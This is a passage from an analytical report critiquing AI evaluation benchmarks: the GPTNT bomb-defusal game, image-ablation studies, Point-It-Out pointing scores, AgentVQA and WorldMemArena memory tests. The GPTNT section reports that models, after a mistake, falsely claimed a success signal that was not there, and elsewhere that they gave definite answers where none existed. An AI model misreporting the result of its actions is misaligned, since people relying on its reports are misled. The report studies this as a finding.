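For some modules, the comparison shows fairly clearly why models fail. Passwords, the letter-cycling puzzle that COMMA also used, can take 51 clicks. Sonnet 4.6 solved two of ten Passwords bombs in real time and all ten with the clock paused, so it could plainly do the task but ran out of time. On Simon Says, pausing the clock raised the average success rate only from 0% to 6%, so something other than speed must be stopping the models there.

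The single-module time limits exaggerate the effect of speed, though. Parekh and colleagues set each limit by estimating the most turns a module could need and allowing three seconds per turn. For Simon Says, the estimate is 43 turns, so the limit is 129 seconds. A model that takes six seconds per turn gets all 43 turns when the clock is paused but only about 21 in real time. Parekh and colleagues note that model responses often take longer than three seconds, so many real-time games allowed fewer turns than they had estimated a module could need.

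With the clock paused, the models also had less room to think than the paper's phrase "unlimited deliberation" suggests. The harness cut off every response at 1,000 tokens, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning, or set it to the minimum where they could not. In early trials, models had used more than 4,000 reasoning tokens per turn, or about a minute of real time, which is a good reason to switch it off in a three-minute game. But the extra reasoning would have used no game time when the clock was paused, so 24.4% is not the ceiling on what these models could do without time pressure.

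### Removing the partner

Giving one model both the bomb and the manual removes the need to communicate. Parekh and colleagues report that most models improve, but they compare each model alone with its average across all possible partners, including weak ones. When the comparison is with two copies of the same model, the average barely changes, from 24.4% for the pair to 25.1% for the single model. Only Qwen3.5 clearly improved, from 12 solved games out of 110 to 27.

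This small average change combines larger increases and decreases. Without a partner, success rose from 48% to 70% on Wires, which COMMA also used, and from 12% to 26% on Complicated Wires. It fell from 44% to 24% on Memory and from 24% to 12% on Who's on First, both of which have several stages.

A likely explanation is that the partner is also a memory aid. A Defuser with a partner has to describe each stage in a message, which stays in the conversation after the image is gone. A model playing alone may never write the description down. It also has less room to think, because it can write only 1,000 tokens for every three seconds on the timer, while a pair can write up to 2,000. Removing the partner also removes a source of misunderstanding, and the average cannot show how much each of these changes matters.

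### Testing the parts offline

GPTNT also tested skills separately, with single questions outside the game. For the Defuser's role, models answered 640 multiple-choice questions about images of the bomb and were given 665 instructions to pick out an element, such as a particular wire. For the Expert's role, they answered 884 questions about the manual, 499 of which required them to apply its rules.

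| Model | Questions about images | Picking out an element | Applying the rules | One module, two players, paused clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0 | 83.9 | 64.1 | 20.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0 | 80.6 | 67.1 | 39.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.9 | 80.4 | 61.5 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 56.9 | 76.8 | 53.7 | 10.9 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 42.8 | 53.7 | 44.5 | 12.7 |

Gemini 3 Flash beat GPT-5.2 on all three offline measures but solved little more than half as many modules in the game. Small differences in accuracy can compound over many steps, but that cannot explain why the model with the higher offline scores did worse, so the offline tests must omit something that matters in the game.

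Offline tests can miss grounding errors too. Qwen3.5 was only four points behind GPT-5.2 at picking out elements offline. During play, however, it named a label that was not on the screen in 11.4% of its attempts to touch a module, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2. A model that can find a wire in a single image may still lose track of what is on the screen in a long game.

On the image questions, the models on average read text correctly 89% of the time and identified colours correctly 78% of the time, but counted correctly only 46% of the time. When a question fitted several elements and the models should have said it had no unique answer, they scored 7%. This is lower than ordinary guessing would produce, so they evidently preferred to give a definite answer. That is a serious fault in a game where two players describe things to each other, though it is not clearly a failure of any one of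 the four capabilities.

Parekh and colleagues infer that models are weak at state tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date account of a situation as it changes, from the modules that models failed most. They had no offline test of this ability. With the clock paused, average success was 6% on Simon Says and 4% each on Maze, Wire Sequence and Morse Code. Maze has walls that the Defuser cannot see, Wire Sequence has rules that depend on how many wires of each colour have already appeared, and Morse Code requires decoding a blinking light.

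Some evidence supports this inference. Models almost always picked out the right element offline in Maze, Simon Says and Morse Code, so inaccurate clicking is probably not the cause there. The number of steps is not enough to explain the results either, because models solved 38% of Passwords games, which can take more actions than any of those three. But Passwords always shows the letters chosen so far on the screen. The Memory module, which is hard for people, was also fairly easy for models at 44%, since the information it needs is usually in the conversation.

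But the four modules have other features, some shared and some not, that could also explain the failures. Simon Says and Morse Code are the only ones that require reading a sequence of frames, so models may fail to see the flashes correctly. Maze requires spatial reasoning. In Wire Sequence, models picked out the right element only 59% of the time offline. A better test would be to have the harness supply a correct running count of wire colours. If success on Wire Sequence then rose sharply, state tracking would be a much more convincing explanation.

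### Withholding the manual

The game came out in 2015 and its manual is online, so models may have learned the solutions during training. To check, Parekh and colleagues let each model play alone without the manual. The models solved 16.9% of modules, compared with 2.7% for a program that chose plausible actions at random. GPT-5.2 solved all ten Wires bombs. The researchers conclude that every model uses knowledge of the game.

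The random program is a poor baseline for chance here. A Wires module has three to six wires, and the game ends at the third strike, so a player who knows no rules can try three different wires. This always works with three wires, and works 75%, 60% and 50% of the time with four, five and six. If the four counts are equally common, such guessing succeeds 71% of the time. The random program succeeded only 14% of the time, probably because it wasted turns on other actions, and the five models averaged 48%. Only GPT-5.2's perfect score is hard to explain by guessing, which would produce it about 3% of the time.

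Complicated Wires gives even more reason for doubt. InternVL 3.5 solved 60% of these modules without the manual and 10% with it. It was the weakest model on nearly every offline test, so unusually good recall seems unlikely. The player is supposed to cut only some of the wires, but a player who cuts them all should still succeed whenever no more than two should have been left uncut.

Trial and error would also explain a result that puzzled the researchers. When they asked the rule questions again without the manual, accuracy fell to 22.0%, about the chance level of 21.3%, and only Gemini 3 Flash did noticeably better. They suggest that seeing the module helps a model recall that module's rules. That is possible, but the game also allows three attempts and a multiple-choice question only one.

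The models have certainly seen something about the game. When asked how to solve each module, all five gave plausible instructions, and GPT-5.2 wrote out correct Simon Says rules in a game where it had no manual. But the scores without the manual don't measure how much of this knowledge the models use. Changing the rules would be a stronger test, as COMMA did with most of its puzzles and as Parekh and colleagues propose for future versions. A model that relies on memory should do worse with a manual for the changed rules than with the original, even though both contain everything it needs.

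### What a strikeout or a timeout reveals

Parekh and colleagues attribute strikeouts to acting on a wrong belief and timeouts to communicating or acting too inefficiently. This distinction is a useful first way to sort failures, but each kind can hide or cause the other.

On the full bombs, timeouts accounted for 66% of failures in real time and 49% with the clock paused. GPT-5.2 changed the most. Nine of its ten real-time failures were timeouts, while seven of its nine failures with the clock paused were strikeouts. Pausing the clock is very unlikely to have made its beliefs worse, so many of its real-time games would probably have ended in strikeouts if the timer hadn't run out first. In about a quarter of all real-time timeouts on these bombs, the model already had two strikes.

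Mistakes can also cause timeouts, because each strike speeds up the timer and a wrong press in the Memory module sends the players back to its first stage. Slow responses can cause strikeouts. The Button module often requires the Defuser to release a button when the timer shows a certain digit, so a correct decision that comes a second late can result in a strike.

With the clock paused, slow generation cannot cause a timeout. In single-module games that timed out in this setting, Defusers spent 45% of their turns rotating the bomb or zooming, compared with 19% in games they solved. For Gemini 3 Flash the share was 71%. This aimless inspection looks like a failure to plan or to recall what the models had already seen. Under a wall clock, it could easily be mistaken for a lack of speed.

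Strikeouts are more common among wrong decisions but don't identify the cause any more precisely. The Defuser may have misread a wire or clicked the wrong thing, or the Expert may have applied the wrong rule. GPTNT's software records the complete state of the bomb, which the models never see. A tester could compare that record with the players' messages to find the first false statement or wrong action before each strike. This would take more work than counting outcomes but would reveal far more about which capability failed.

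### How minimal the harness is

GPTNT uses a deliberately minimal harness. On each turn the model writes its thoughts and then one action, with no planning module or external memory. Parekh and colleagues argue that a richer harness would mix the model's capabilities with those of the surrounding software, and that any delay it added would use up game time. The first argument is strong for comparing models, given how much changing two rules improved the Pac-Man agent described earlier, while the second applies only when the game runs on the wall clock.

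However, even this harness makes grounding much easier. It draws a letter next to every element the Defuser can touch, so the model only has to name a letter. In the offline test, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 4.5% when it had to give screen coordinates instead. Without the letters, it would presumably have been nearly helpless in the game. The researchers reasonably added them so that poor aim would not obscure the other abilities being tested, but this means GPTNT tests only part of grounding.

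The letters also introduce errors. Some open models described the coloured labels to the Expert as parts of the bomb, despite being instructed not to, and the Expert then searched the manual for a module that does not exist.

An earlier version of the harness used tool calling, a standard format in which the software has to return a message after every action. The message was "Final response processed," and models treated this as confirmation that they had succeeded. After a mistake, they would often report a green light that was not there, and the two players would congratulate each other while the timer ran down. Parekh and colleagues dropped tool calling for this reason. A tester who kept it could have mistaken the false reports for a severe grounding problem in the models.

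### Why the order of removal matters

If the demands acted separately, it would not matter which one a tester removed first. GPTNT allows a check, because the researchers ran both full bombs and single modules with both clocks. The single-module averages count all eleven types equally, while the full bombs contain more of the easy ones. Weighting the single-module results to match the ten bombs gives these success rates:

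| | Wall clock | Paused clock | Gain from pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules on full bombs | 9.5% | 18.3% | 8.8 points |
| Modules on their own, same mix | 12.3% | 29.4% | 17.1 points |
| Gain from isolating the module | 2.8 points | 11.1 points | |

Pausing the clock and isolating the modules together add 19.9 points, but which one appears to address the main problem depends on the order in which they are applied. Pausing the clock first adds 8.8 points, and then isolating the modules adds 11.1. If the modules are isolated first, that adds only 2.8 points, and pausing the clock adds the other 17.1.

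Ratios are a little more stable than differences. Pausing the clock multiplied the success rate by 1.9 on full bombs and by 2.4 on single modules. In the simple model from the start of this report, where the probabilities of success multiply, removing a demand always multiplies the score by the same factor, but the gain in points depends on which demands remain. The two ratios are compatible with that model, since the 9.5% is based on only 15 solved modules.

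The same statistical model accounts for the number of defused bombs. If success on each module is independent, a language model's chance of defusing a bomb is the product of its success rates on the bomb's modules. With the single-module rates measured while the clock was paused, this predicts 1.4 defusals in 50 attempts, and the models achieved two. With the real-time rates, it predicts about 0.01. The headline result of zero defusals was therefore almost inevitable given the single-module rates, and many different combinations of weaknesses would have produced it.

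Even a stable ratio would not identify a capability, because each stage changed more than one thing. Pausing the clock also made the players take turns and kept the bomb from changing between the Defuser's image and its action. Isolating a module removed visual clutter, but it also gave the players three strikes for one module instead of for three or four, and often more time. For example, the fifth bomb allowed 180 seconds for three modules whose separate limits add up to 291, and every model timed out on it even with the clock paused.

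Parekh and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment by swapping one player at a time, covering all 25 combinations of Defuser and Expert. The choice of Defuser mattered more. Average success varied by 22.6 percentage points across Defusers and 12.5 across Experts. With Gemini 3 Flash as the Expert, replacing a Gemini Defuser with Sonnet 4.6 raised success from 20.9% to 40.9%, so Gemini's weak results when paired with itself evidently come more from how it handles the bomb than from how it uses the manual. Success also depended on the pairing. With GPT-5.2 as the Expert, it was 38.2% with a GPT-5.2 Defuser and 32.7% with Sonnet 4.6, but only 13.6% with Gemini 3 Flash, which did better with every other Expert except Qwen3.5.

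## Point-It-Out: scoring grounding by where a model points

About half of GPTNT's offline test for the Defuser consisted of multiple-choice questions about images. Many benchmarks test grounding this way, but a correct choice is weak evidence that the model found the right thing in the image. If a question asks whether a kettle, a pillow, a bicycle or a printer is on the stove in a photo of a kitchen, general knowledge is enough to pick the kettle. The wording can also give hints, since "the only clean cup" implies that the other cups are dirty. A model that recognises the kettle may still be unable to locate it in the photo, which it would have to do to guide a robot arm.

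### Removing the image

A tester can check for such shortcuts with an ablation, asking the same questions without the image and measuring how much accuracy drops. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), for example, models that received noise instead of the images still averaged about 95% on ordinary commonsense questions.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) ran this control on GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, using six well-known image and video benchmarks. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images or videos.

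That figure includes lucky guesses. MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions, has four options per question in the version they used, so its chance level is 25%. The last column below subtracts those 25 points from both scores before dividing:

| Model on MMMU-Pro | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
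| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

Even after the correction, the models could get between a third and slightly more than half of their score from the question text alone. But the counts behind this table conflict with one of the paper's strongest claims, that text contributed more than images for every model on every benchmark. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% without images and 69% with them, so the images added 37 points, more than the 32 it scored from text alone.

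In the control without images, GPT-5.1 usually did worse when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess than when the prompt was unchanged. A tester who mentions the missing image will therefore tend to underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone.

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. This left only about a quarter of the questions in three benchmarks. The filter also deletes good questions that a model guessed correctly by luck. If three models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 58% of four-option questions, and the filter removed 75% of MMMU-Pro. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes the same problem. At least one of five models answered 61% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, but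 random guessing would have produced 70%. For open-ended questions, which are hard to guess, the figure was 17.5%.

Newer models can still answer many questions from the text alone. In *HumanVQA*, GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% with images and 54.3% without. Better questions can largely prevent this. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that open models correctly answered 40–69% of its easiest questions with the image and 5–9% without it.

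A benchmark that passes this control has questions that need the image. The control can't show whether a model used the image on a particular question, because the output alone doesn't reveal this, as *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes. It also can't show whether the model could locate anything in the image. A pointing test requires the model to give a location, and guessing helps much less there because a random point lands on a target that covers 1% of the image 1% of the time.

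### From naming a thing to using it

Xue, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Point-It-Out*, built a pointing benchmark from photos of homes, kitchens, roads and robot arms. It has three stages:

| Stage | What the model must locate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Named target | A thing or part that the text describes | "The handle of the second-level drawer" |
| Task target | The place or object that a task calls for | "Where should I push to close the drawer?" |
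| Path | A route for a robot's gripper, drawn as a series of points | "Close the top drawer by pushing the handle" |

The named-target and task-target stages together have 501 questions about 241 images. For each question, a person outlined the correct region, called the mask. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o answered with a rectangular box, while some models trained for pointing, such as Molmo, answered with points.

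The score for a box starts from intersection over union (IoU), the area the box and the mask share divided by the total area they cover together. A rectangle can't fit an irregular shape exactly, so Xue and colleagues divide the model's IoU by the IoU of the tightest box that encloses the mask.

Suppose the drawer handle is a horizontal bar from x = 40 to 60 and y = 50 to 54, in an image 100 units wide and 100 high with y measured from the top. A leg 2 units wide and 6 units long hangs from each end of the bar, so the handle's area is 80 + 12 + 12 = 104. The tightest box around the handle runs from x = 40 to 60 and y = 50 to 60 and has an area of 200, so its IoU with the handle is 104/200 = 0.52.

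| Model's box | Shared area | Combined area | IoU | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightest box around the handle | 104 | 200 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Same box, 5 units too far right | 72 | 232 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Whole drawer front (x 20–80, y 40–70) | 104 | 1,800 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Bar of the handle only | 80 | 104 | 0.77 | 1.48 |

The rule works well for the first three boxes. A model that finds the drawer but not its handle scores close to zero. The last row shows a flaw, because a box that leaves out the legs scores higher than the supposedly perfect one, and the published formula has no upper limit.

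Scoring a point by whether it falls inside the mask penalises a model that points to the centre of the tightest box. That centre, (50, 55), lies in the gap below the bar, so the point misses the handle. *PhysMoE* (Liu, Liang et al., 2026) discusses this difficulty in the context of training models to point. It also notes that many tasks have several valid contact points, so a model shouldn't lose credit for choosing a different one from the annotator's.

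Xue and colleagues do not explain how they make scores for points comparable to scores for boxes, so small differences between Molmo, which points, and a model that draws boxes mean little.

### Results by stage

The study covered 14 models from 2024 and 2025. RoboRefer, Molmo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL did best on both named targets and task targets, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Xue and colleagues attribute their lead to training data that includes locations. Every model did worse on task targets than on named targets. The hardest named targets were parts of objects, on which even Qwen and Molmo scored below 0.5. The hardest task targets were the places to touch or operate something. Molmo was the best at finding where to operate an object but scored below 0.4.

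The models ranked differently on paths. Gemini 2.5 Pro received almost 4 out of 5, and OpenAI's o3 also did well, while Molmo and Qwen did poorly. Many different paths can complete a task, so there was no single correct path to compare with. People rated the paths instead, and so did o4-mini, which was also one of the models in the study.

Xue and colleagues conclude that locating single targets is necessary but not sufficient for drawing a good path. That is plausible, but Qwen's weakness on paths may also come partly from its prompt. OpenAI's models received tips about contact points and a field for breaking down the task, while Qwen received a single sentence asking for a sequence of points.

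The finding that general-purpose models are poor at locating things is out of date. *EPIC-Bench* (Shan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared 89 models on 6,661 location tasks. GPT-5.5 averaged 50.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 54.8, while the best model built for robots averaged 39.3.

Newer Point-It-Out scores come from other teams' reruns, which may use a different scoring rule from the original. In *Capek 0.5*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) counted points inside the mask and obtained scores from 54.4 to 71.6, which are not comparable with the 2025 results. Liu and colleagues tested three of the same models. Among those three, HY-Embodied came last in the *Capek 0.5* rerun, with 62.2, and first in Liu and colleagues' rerun, with 65.3. The differences are only a few points, but this is another example of models ranking differently under a different harness.

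### Where reasoning comes back in

"Point to the handle of the pan" tests whether a model can find a part it has been told about. "Point to where you would grip the pan" has the same answer, but the model must also know that people hold pans by the handle. If a benchmark asked both kinds of question about every image, the difference in scores would show how much the extra inference lowers accuracy.

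Point-It-Out does not pair its questions like this. Its named targets include many whole objects, such as a sink or a stop sign, while its task targets are often small parts. The drop between the stages could therefore come from models not knowing how people use things, having difficulty with small parts, or both.

The results within each stage suggest that difficulty with parts is a major cause. Models did badly on parts even when the question named them and required no inference. They did fairly well on task questions such as "My hand is wet. What can I use to dry it?", which require inference but usually have a whole object as the answer. Models that can write a recipe surely know which part of a pan to grip, but they may struggle to apply that knowledge to an unfamiliar object at an odd angle. The benchmark cannot separate this difficulty from imprecise pointing.

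Other tests do not settle the issue. In EPIC-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.8 on finding objects by basic attributes such as colour and 30.4 on finding the region to operate or use, while GPT-5.5 scored 57.8 and 24.6. But the scoring exaggerates this gap. Shan and colleagues compare boxes with masks without correcting for shape, so a perfect box around the drawer handle above would score only 0.52. Their object-finding score also gives credit for counting the targets correctly. *MolmoPoint* (2026) reports that on Point-Bench, another pointing test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.7% on questions about where to act and 70.3% on spatial questions. The same model scored below 0.4 on the corresponding where-to-act questions in Point-It-Out, which suggests that results depend heavily on the choice of targets and the scoring rule.

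Shan and colleagues also tested models with an oracle input on four kinds of navigation and manipulation task. They shaded the objects that an instruction referred to, so the model did not have to find them. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 34.0 to 45.4 but raised the scores of four other model configurations by only 0.7 to 6.2 points. Finding the objects was evidently only part of the difficulty. But the shading did not mark the answer itself, so the models still had to reason about the task and locate the right region.

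A cleaner test would add a text-only question to the pair, such as "Which part of a pan do you grip?" If a model answers it correctly and can point to the handle when asked, but points to the wrong place when asked where to grip, it has trouble combining the two skills. Pointing can also be almost entirely a test of inference. *SceneFunRI* (2026) tests whether models can locate useful objects hidden from view, and the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded about 15% of the time on the stricter measure.

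### AgentVQA: an agent's decisions as multiple-choice questions

In *AgentVQA*, Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026) did the opposite and turned agents' tasks, including pointing tasks, into multiple-choice questions. They collected 1,000 questions from 23 datasets, with 200 in each of five domains. A typical web question gives a phone screen, a goal and four possible actions, such as tapping at one of three positions or opening a menu.

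They object to open pointing because a box around a pair of scissors includes a lot of background, so a click that misses the scissors can still count as correct. Requiring a click within a fixed distance of the target's centre instead rejects valid clicks on large buttons. These are good arguments against boxes and distance limits, but a mask like those in Point-It-Out avoids both errors.

The wrong options, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, were close to the right one in position or meaning to make guessing harder. Gemini and Claude then screened the questions, and people reviewed those that remained, leaving about 22% of the candidates.

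| Model | Average | Robotics | Spatial planning | Games | First-person video | Web agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.5 | 52.5 | 62.5 | 70.0 | 67.0 | 40.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 64.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, high reasoning | 55.0 | 45.5 | 51.0 | 62.5 | 69.0 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, no reasoning | 38.2 | 30.5 | 41.0 | 44.5 | 59.0 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.0 | 33.0 | 41.0 | 50.5 | 60.0 | 35.5 |
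| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.0 | 19.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 | 49.0 | 18.5 |

All figures are percentages, and random guessing would score 25%. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the best of 22 models. On web tasks, seven models scored below 25%. GPT-5.6-sol without reasoning was nearly three standard errors below 25%, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Models that have found roughly the right area probably tend to pick the near-miss options, so a very low score here doesn't necessarily mean that a model sees nothing useful.

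Gupta and colleagues found that shuffling the options hardly changed the scores and that always choosing the same letter gave 22–28%. Neither check shows how much a model could infer from the text alone. Measuring that would require removing the images, which they do not report doing. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, includes one test without the image and another without the question but with the image and options. Both tests would be useful here. Text probably helps little in choosing between nearby screen coordinates, but it may help more with a question about what someone in a video will do next.

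### Rankings and causes of failure

Gupta and colleagues compared AgentVQA's ranking of models with rankings on general benchmarks, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.67 with MMMU-Pro, 0.59 with GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions without images) and 0.44 with ChartQAPro (questions about charts). They conclude that general benchmarks do not reliably predict how well a model will do on agent tasks.

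Noise may explain some of the disagreement. The comparison used only 150 to 250 questions from each general benchmark, which gives each score a standard error of about 3 or 4 percentage points, enough to swap the order of models with similar scores. Still, a benchmark about charts surprisingly agreed less with AgentVQA than a test with no images did.

Model rankings on AgentVQA's spatial questions matched those on SpatialWorld, a benchmark in which agents act in simulated environments, much more closely, with a correlation of 0.895 across 12 models. This is good evidence that fixed questions can rank models efficiently in a closely matched domain. It doesn't show that the two benchmarks measure the same capability, since a generally stronger model would tend to do better on both.

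To find out why models fail, Gupta and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro explain its answers and then sort its own mistakes into categories. It attributed 78% of its web errors to not finding the right element on the screen, 71% of its game errors to misreading the picture, and 65% of its robotics errors to confusing spatial relations. The researchers conclude that models mostly fail before they reach high-level planning.

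They checked 100 of these labels by hand, which is reassuring, but a model that misread an image is unreliable at identifying its own error. The question format also makes this conclusion more likely. Two of the four web datasets ask only where to click, so nearly every mistake on them is a grounding error by design, and a model that chooses a single action has few chances to make an error in planning a sequence.

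### What a fixed question leaves out

Turning a task into a fixed question removes the feedback loop that makes a model an agent. The model never receives the result of its choice, so it can't detect or correct a mistake, and a mistake can't affect later steps. The test designer also chooses the situation, so the dataset may not include the screens an agent would reach after an earlier mistake.

Multiple choice goes further by listing the possible actions, so a model in AgentVQA only has to recognise the right one among four, whereas an agent on a real phone has to come up with it. The format also excludes situations with several good actions. For example, a model asked to delete a Lyft account could start by tapping the Lyft icon or by opening the list of apps to find Lyft there. AgentVQA removed or repaired such questions to make scoring fair, but choosing between several workable routes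 is a normal part of an agent's job.

Point-It-Out requires the model to produce a location rather than recognise one, but it also ends after a single answer. Such a test can miss grounding errors that appear only during play, as Qwen3.5's results in GPTNT showed. This is compatible with the high correlation between AgentVQA and SpatialWorld, because a test can rank a dozen models of very different strength well and still put two similarly strong models in the wrong order.

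Fixed questions also supply information that an agent would have to keep track of. AgentVQA's phone-navigation questions include a written list of previous actions. When Gupta and colleagues removed it, the average performance of five models fell by about 10%, so the models were using the history. But reading a list of past actions is much easier than working out which details will matter later in a long task and remembering them.

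## WorldMemArena and VISTA: where memory fails and what supplies it

When an agent needs a detail from earlier in a long task, that detail may still be in the model's context, meaning the text and images that the harness sends with the next request. It may instead be in storage outside the context, such as a file or a database, and the agent has to retrieve it. Or it may be lost because nothing recorded it while it was visible.

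The kettle robot, which needs the note about the back-left burner, can fail in all three cases. If the note is in its context among a hundred other turns, the model may overlook it. If the note is in a database, a search for "kettle" may not return it. If the harness deleted the hallway image and the robot wrote nothing down, no search can recover the note. A robot that misread the note will light the wrong burner even with a perfect memory. Deleting the history, as Ossowski and colleagues did with COMMA, shows whether the history mattered but not which of these problems caused a failure.

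### Four scores for one memory

*WorldMemArena* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores a memory system at four stages: writing, maintaining, retrieving and using a memory. A memory system here is software that saves information from past sessions and finds it again, usually with the help of a language model. The project page and conference abstract list 400 tasks. The full paper lists 461, although its totals for sessions and images match those on the project page.

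Of the 400 tasks, 38 follow an invented person or project through about 18 sessions each. The other 362 come from recordings of agents using websites and office programs or acting in simulated houses and Minecraft. The system receives one session at a time and has to answer questions at several checkpoints. For each session, the benchmark lists about ten facts worth keeping, three updates that make an older fact obsolete, and two distractors, such as jokes, that the system should not save. The benchmark also lists the facts needed to answer each question.

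The paper gives a user moving house as an example of an update, and an invented task based on that example can illustrate the four stages. In session 2, the user gives an address and sends a photo of a blue front door. In session 7, the user moves, sends a photo of a green front door and jokes about moving to the Moon next. In session 12, the user asks what colour door a courier should look for.

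| Stage | What the system should do | Score | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Save each address and door colour as it comes up | Share of the listed facts saved, weighted by importance | It saves the new address but not the new colour |
| Maintaining | Replace the old door with the new one and ignore the Moon | 1 if only the new fact remains, 0.5 if both remain, 0 if only the old one does; distractors have a separate score | It keeps both doors |
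| Retrieving | Find the green door | Share of the needed facts among the retrieved items, of which there are at most ten | It finds old conversations about deliveries |
| Using | Answer "green" | Correct, hallucinated (a wrong answer) or omitted (no answer) | It retrieves "green" and answers "blue" |

Evaluating the writing stage reveals some misread images. If the system saves the new door as black, the language model judging the saved memories should label this a hallucination, because it contradicts the session. But if the system saves only "photo of a front door", the colour counts as unwritten, and the score doesn't show whether the system failed to make out the colour or recognised it but didn't save it.

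WorldMemArena also tests fewer of an agent's abilities than its title suggests. The system only reads recordings of actions that another agent chose and answers questions. It never decides where to look, and a false memory cannot lead it to take a wrong action.

### Where memory systems fail

Liu and colleagues tested ten memory systems, all built on GPT-5.4-nano, a small model. These are six of them:

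| System | Facts written | Updates handled | Distractors rejected | Needed facts retrieved | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemGPT | 85.2 | 58.2 | 25.4 | 85.0 | 57.8 |
| A-Mem | 52.5 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 74.2 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 86.2 | 59.0 | 28.2 | 73.4 | 51.9 |
| M2A | 86.8 | 56.4 | 23.4 | 64.6 | 50.1 |
| SimpleMem | 78.8 | 53.4 | 24.8 | 48.0 | 42.9 |
| AUGUSTUS | 84.6 | 57.4 | 28.9 | 57.3 | 42.0 |

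MemGPT and AUGUSTUS wrote down almost the same share of the facts, but MemGPT answered 58% of the questions correctly and AUGUSTUS 42%. The difference appears at retrieval, where MemGPT found 85% of the needed facts and AUGUSTUS 57%. Across all ten systems, correct answers have a correlation of 0.01 with facts written and 0.87 with facts retrieved. Ten systems is a small sample, but the difference between the correlations is large, and Liu and colleagues likewise identify retrieval as a key bottleneck.

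The writing score predicts so little partly because a system that saves everything will score well on it. Most of the systems with high writing scores rejected only about a quarter of the distractors. A-Mem saved far fewer facts, but it rejected 59% of the distractors and came second in correct answers.

A system that saves every new fact and never deletes an old one would score 50% on updates, because it earns half credit each time. All ten systems scored only slightly higher, between 53% and 59%. They barely maintained their memories, and in the example they would usually have kept both doors in memory.

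Retrieving the right facts didn't guarantee correct answers either. MemGPT found 85% of the needed facts but answered only 58% of the questions correctly. It answered 22% incorrectly and left 20% unanswered. Some of these failures are probably due to the small model that wrote the answers, so a stronger model might do better with the same retrieved facts.

A system can score higher at a later stage than at an earlier one. A-Mem saved 52.5% of the listed facts but retrieved 74.2% of the needed ones. Since no system can retrieve what it never saved, either the questions mostly concern facts that A-Mem did save, or the judge is more lenient about retrieval than about writing. So a tester can't subtract one column from the next to find the share of failures that each stage caused.

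Liu and colleagues also put the whole history into the context of five models, so that nothing had to be saved or searched for. DeepSeek V4 did best, with 69.1% correct. The same model got 50.3% when OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness, managed its memory. This 19-point drop is a fairly direct measure of what can go wrong between an observation and its later use. The 31% that DeepSeek V4 missed with the full history in context must have other causes, such as overlooking a fact, misreading an image or reasoning badly. Putting everything in context doesn't work well for every model, since Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 36.7% that way.

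Most systems did worse on the recorded agent runs than on the invented lives and projects, where people tend to state the important facts in conversation. In the recordings, a system has to notice that a click did nothing or that a drawer is now open. Liu and colleagues found that memories often omitted failed actions, feedback from tools and visual details.

### When a caption replaces the image

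MemGPT and A-Mem, the two systems with the most correct answers, store captions instead of images. If the caption of the hallway photo is "a handwritten note on a wall", the information about the burner is lost. If it is "a note saying that only the back-left burner works", the robot only has to remember a sentence, so the test measures text memory instead of visual memory. In both cases, the score depends on a caption that someone wrote before knowing the question.

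A tester can measure this effect by running the same questions with images and with captions. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *M³Exam*, using conversations that include photos, charts and documents. Access to the originals raised scores only modestly overall, but by up to 0.300 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on questions that require reasoning about visual evidence, and by up to 0.116 on questions about finding the right file. Most of the benchmark can therefore be answered from text, so a total score would hide how well a model does on the questions that need images.

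In *Mem-Gallery*, Bei, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave text-only systems image captions written by GPT-5.1. The best of these systems scored 0.623 for word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.697 for the best system that stored images. Images helped most with finding a particular picture and learning from visual examples, but hardly helped on questions labelled as visual reasoning. When a language model judged the answers, MemGPT scored highest using only captions, with 0.615 compared with 0.609 for the best image-based system. In LoCoMo, an older benchmark whose conversations also contain images, adding the images made little consistent difference.

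One drawback of storing images is that each takes up much more of the context than a caption. When Bei and colleagues put entire histories into the context, the version with images scored 0.335 and the version with captions scored 0.363. An alternative is to keep the images outside the context and retrieve one only when the model needs it.

### The ARC-AGI-3 games and the action-efficiency score

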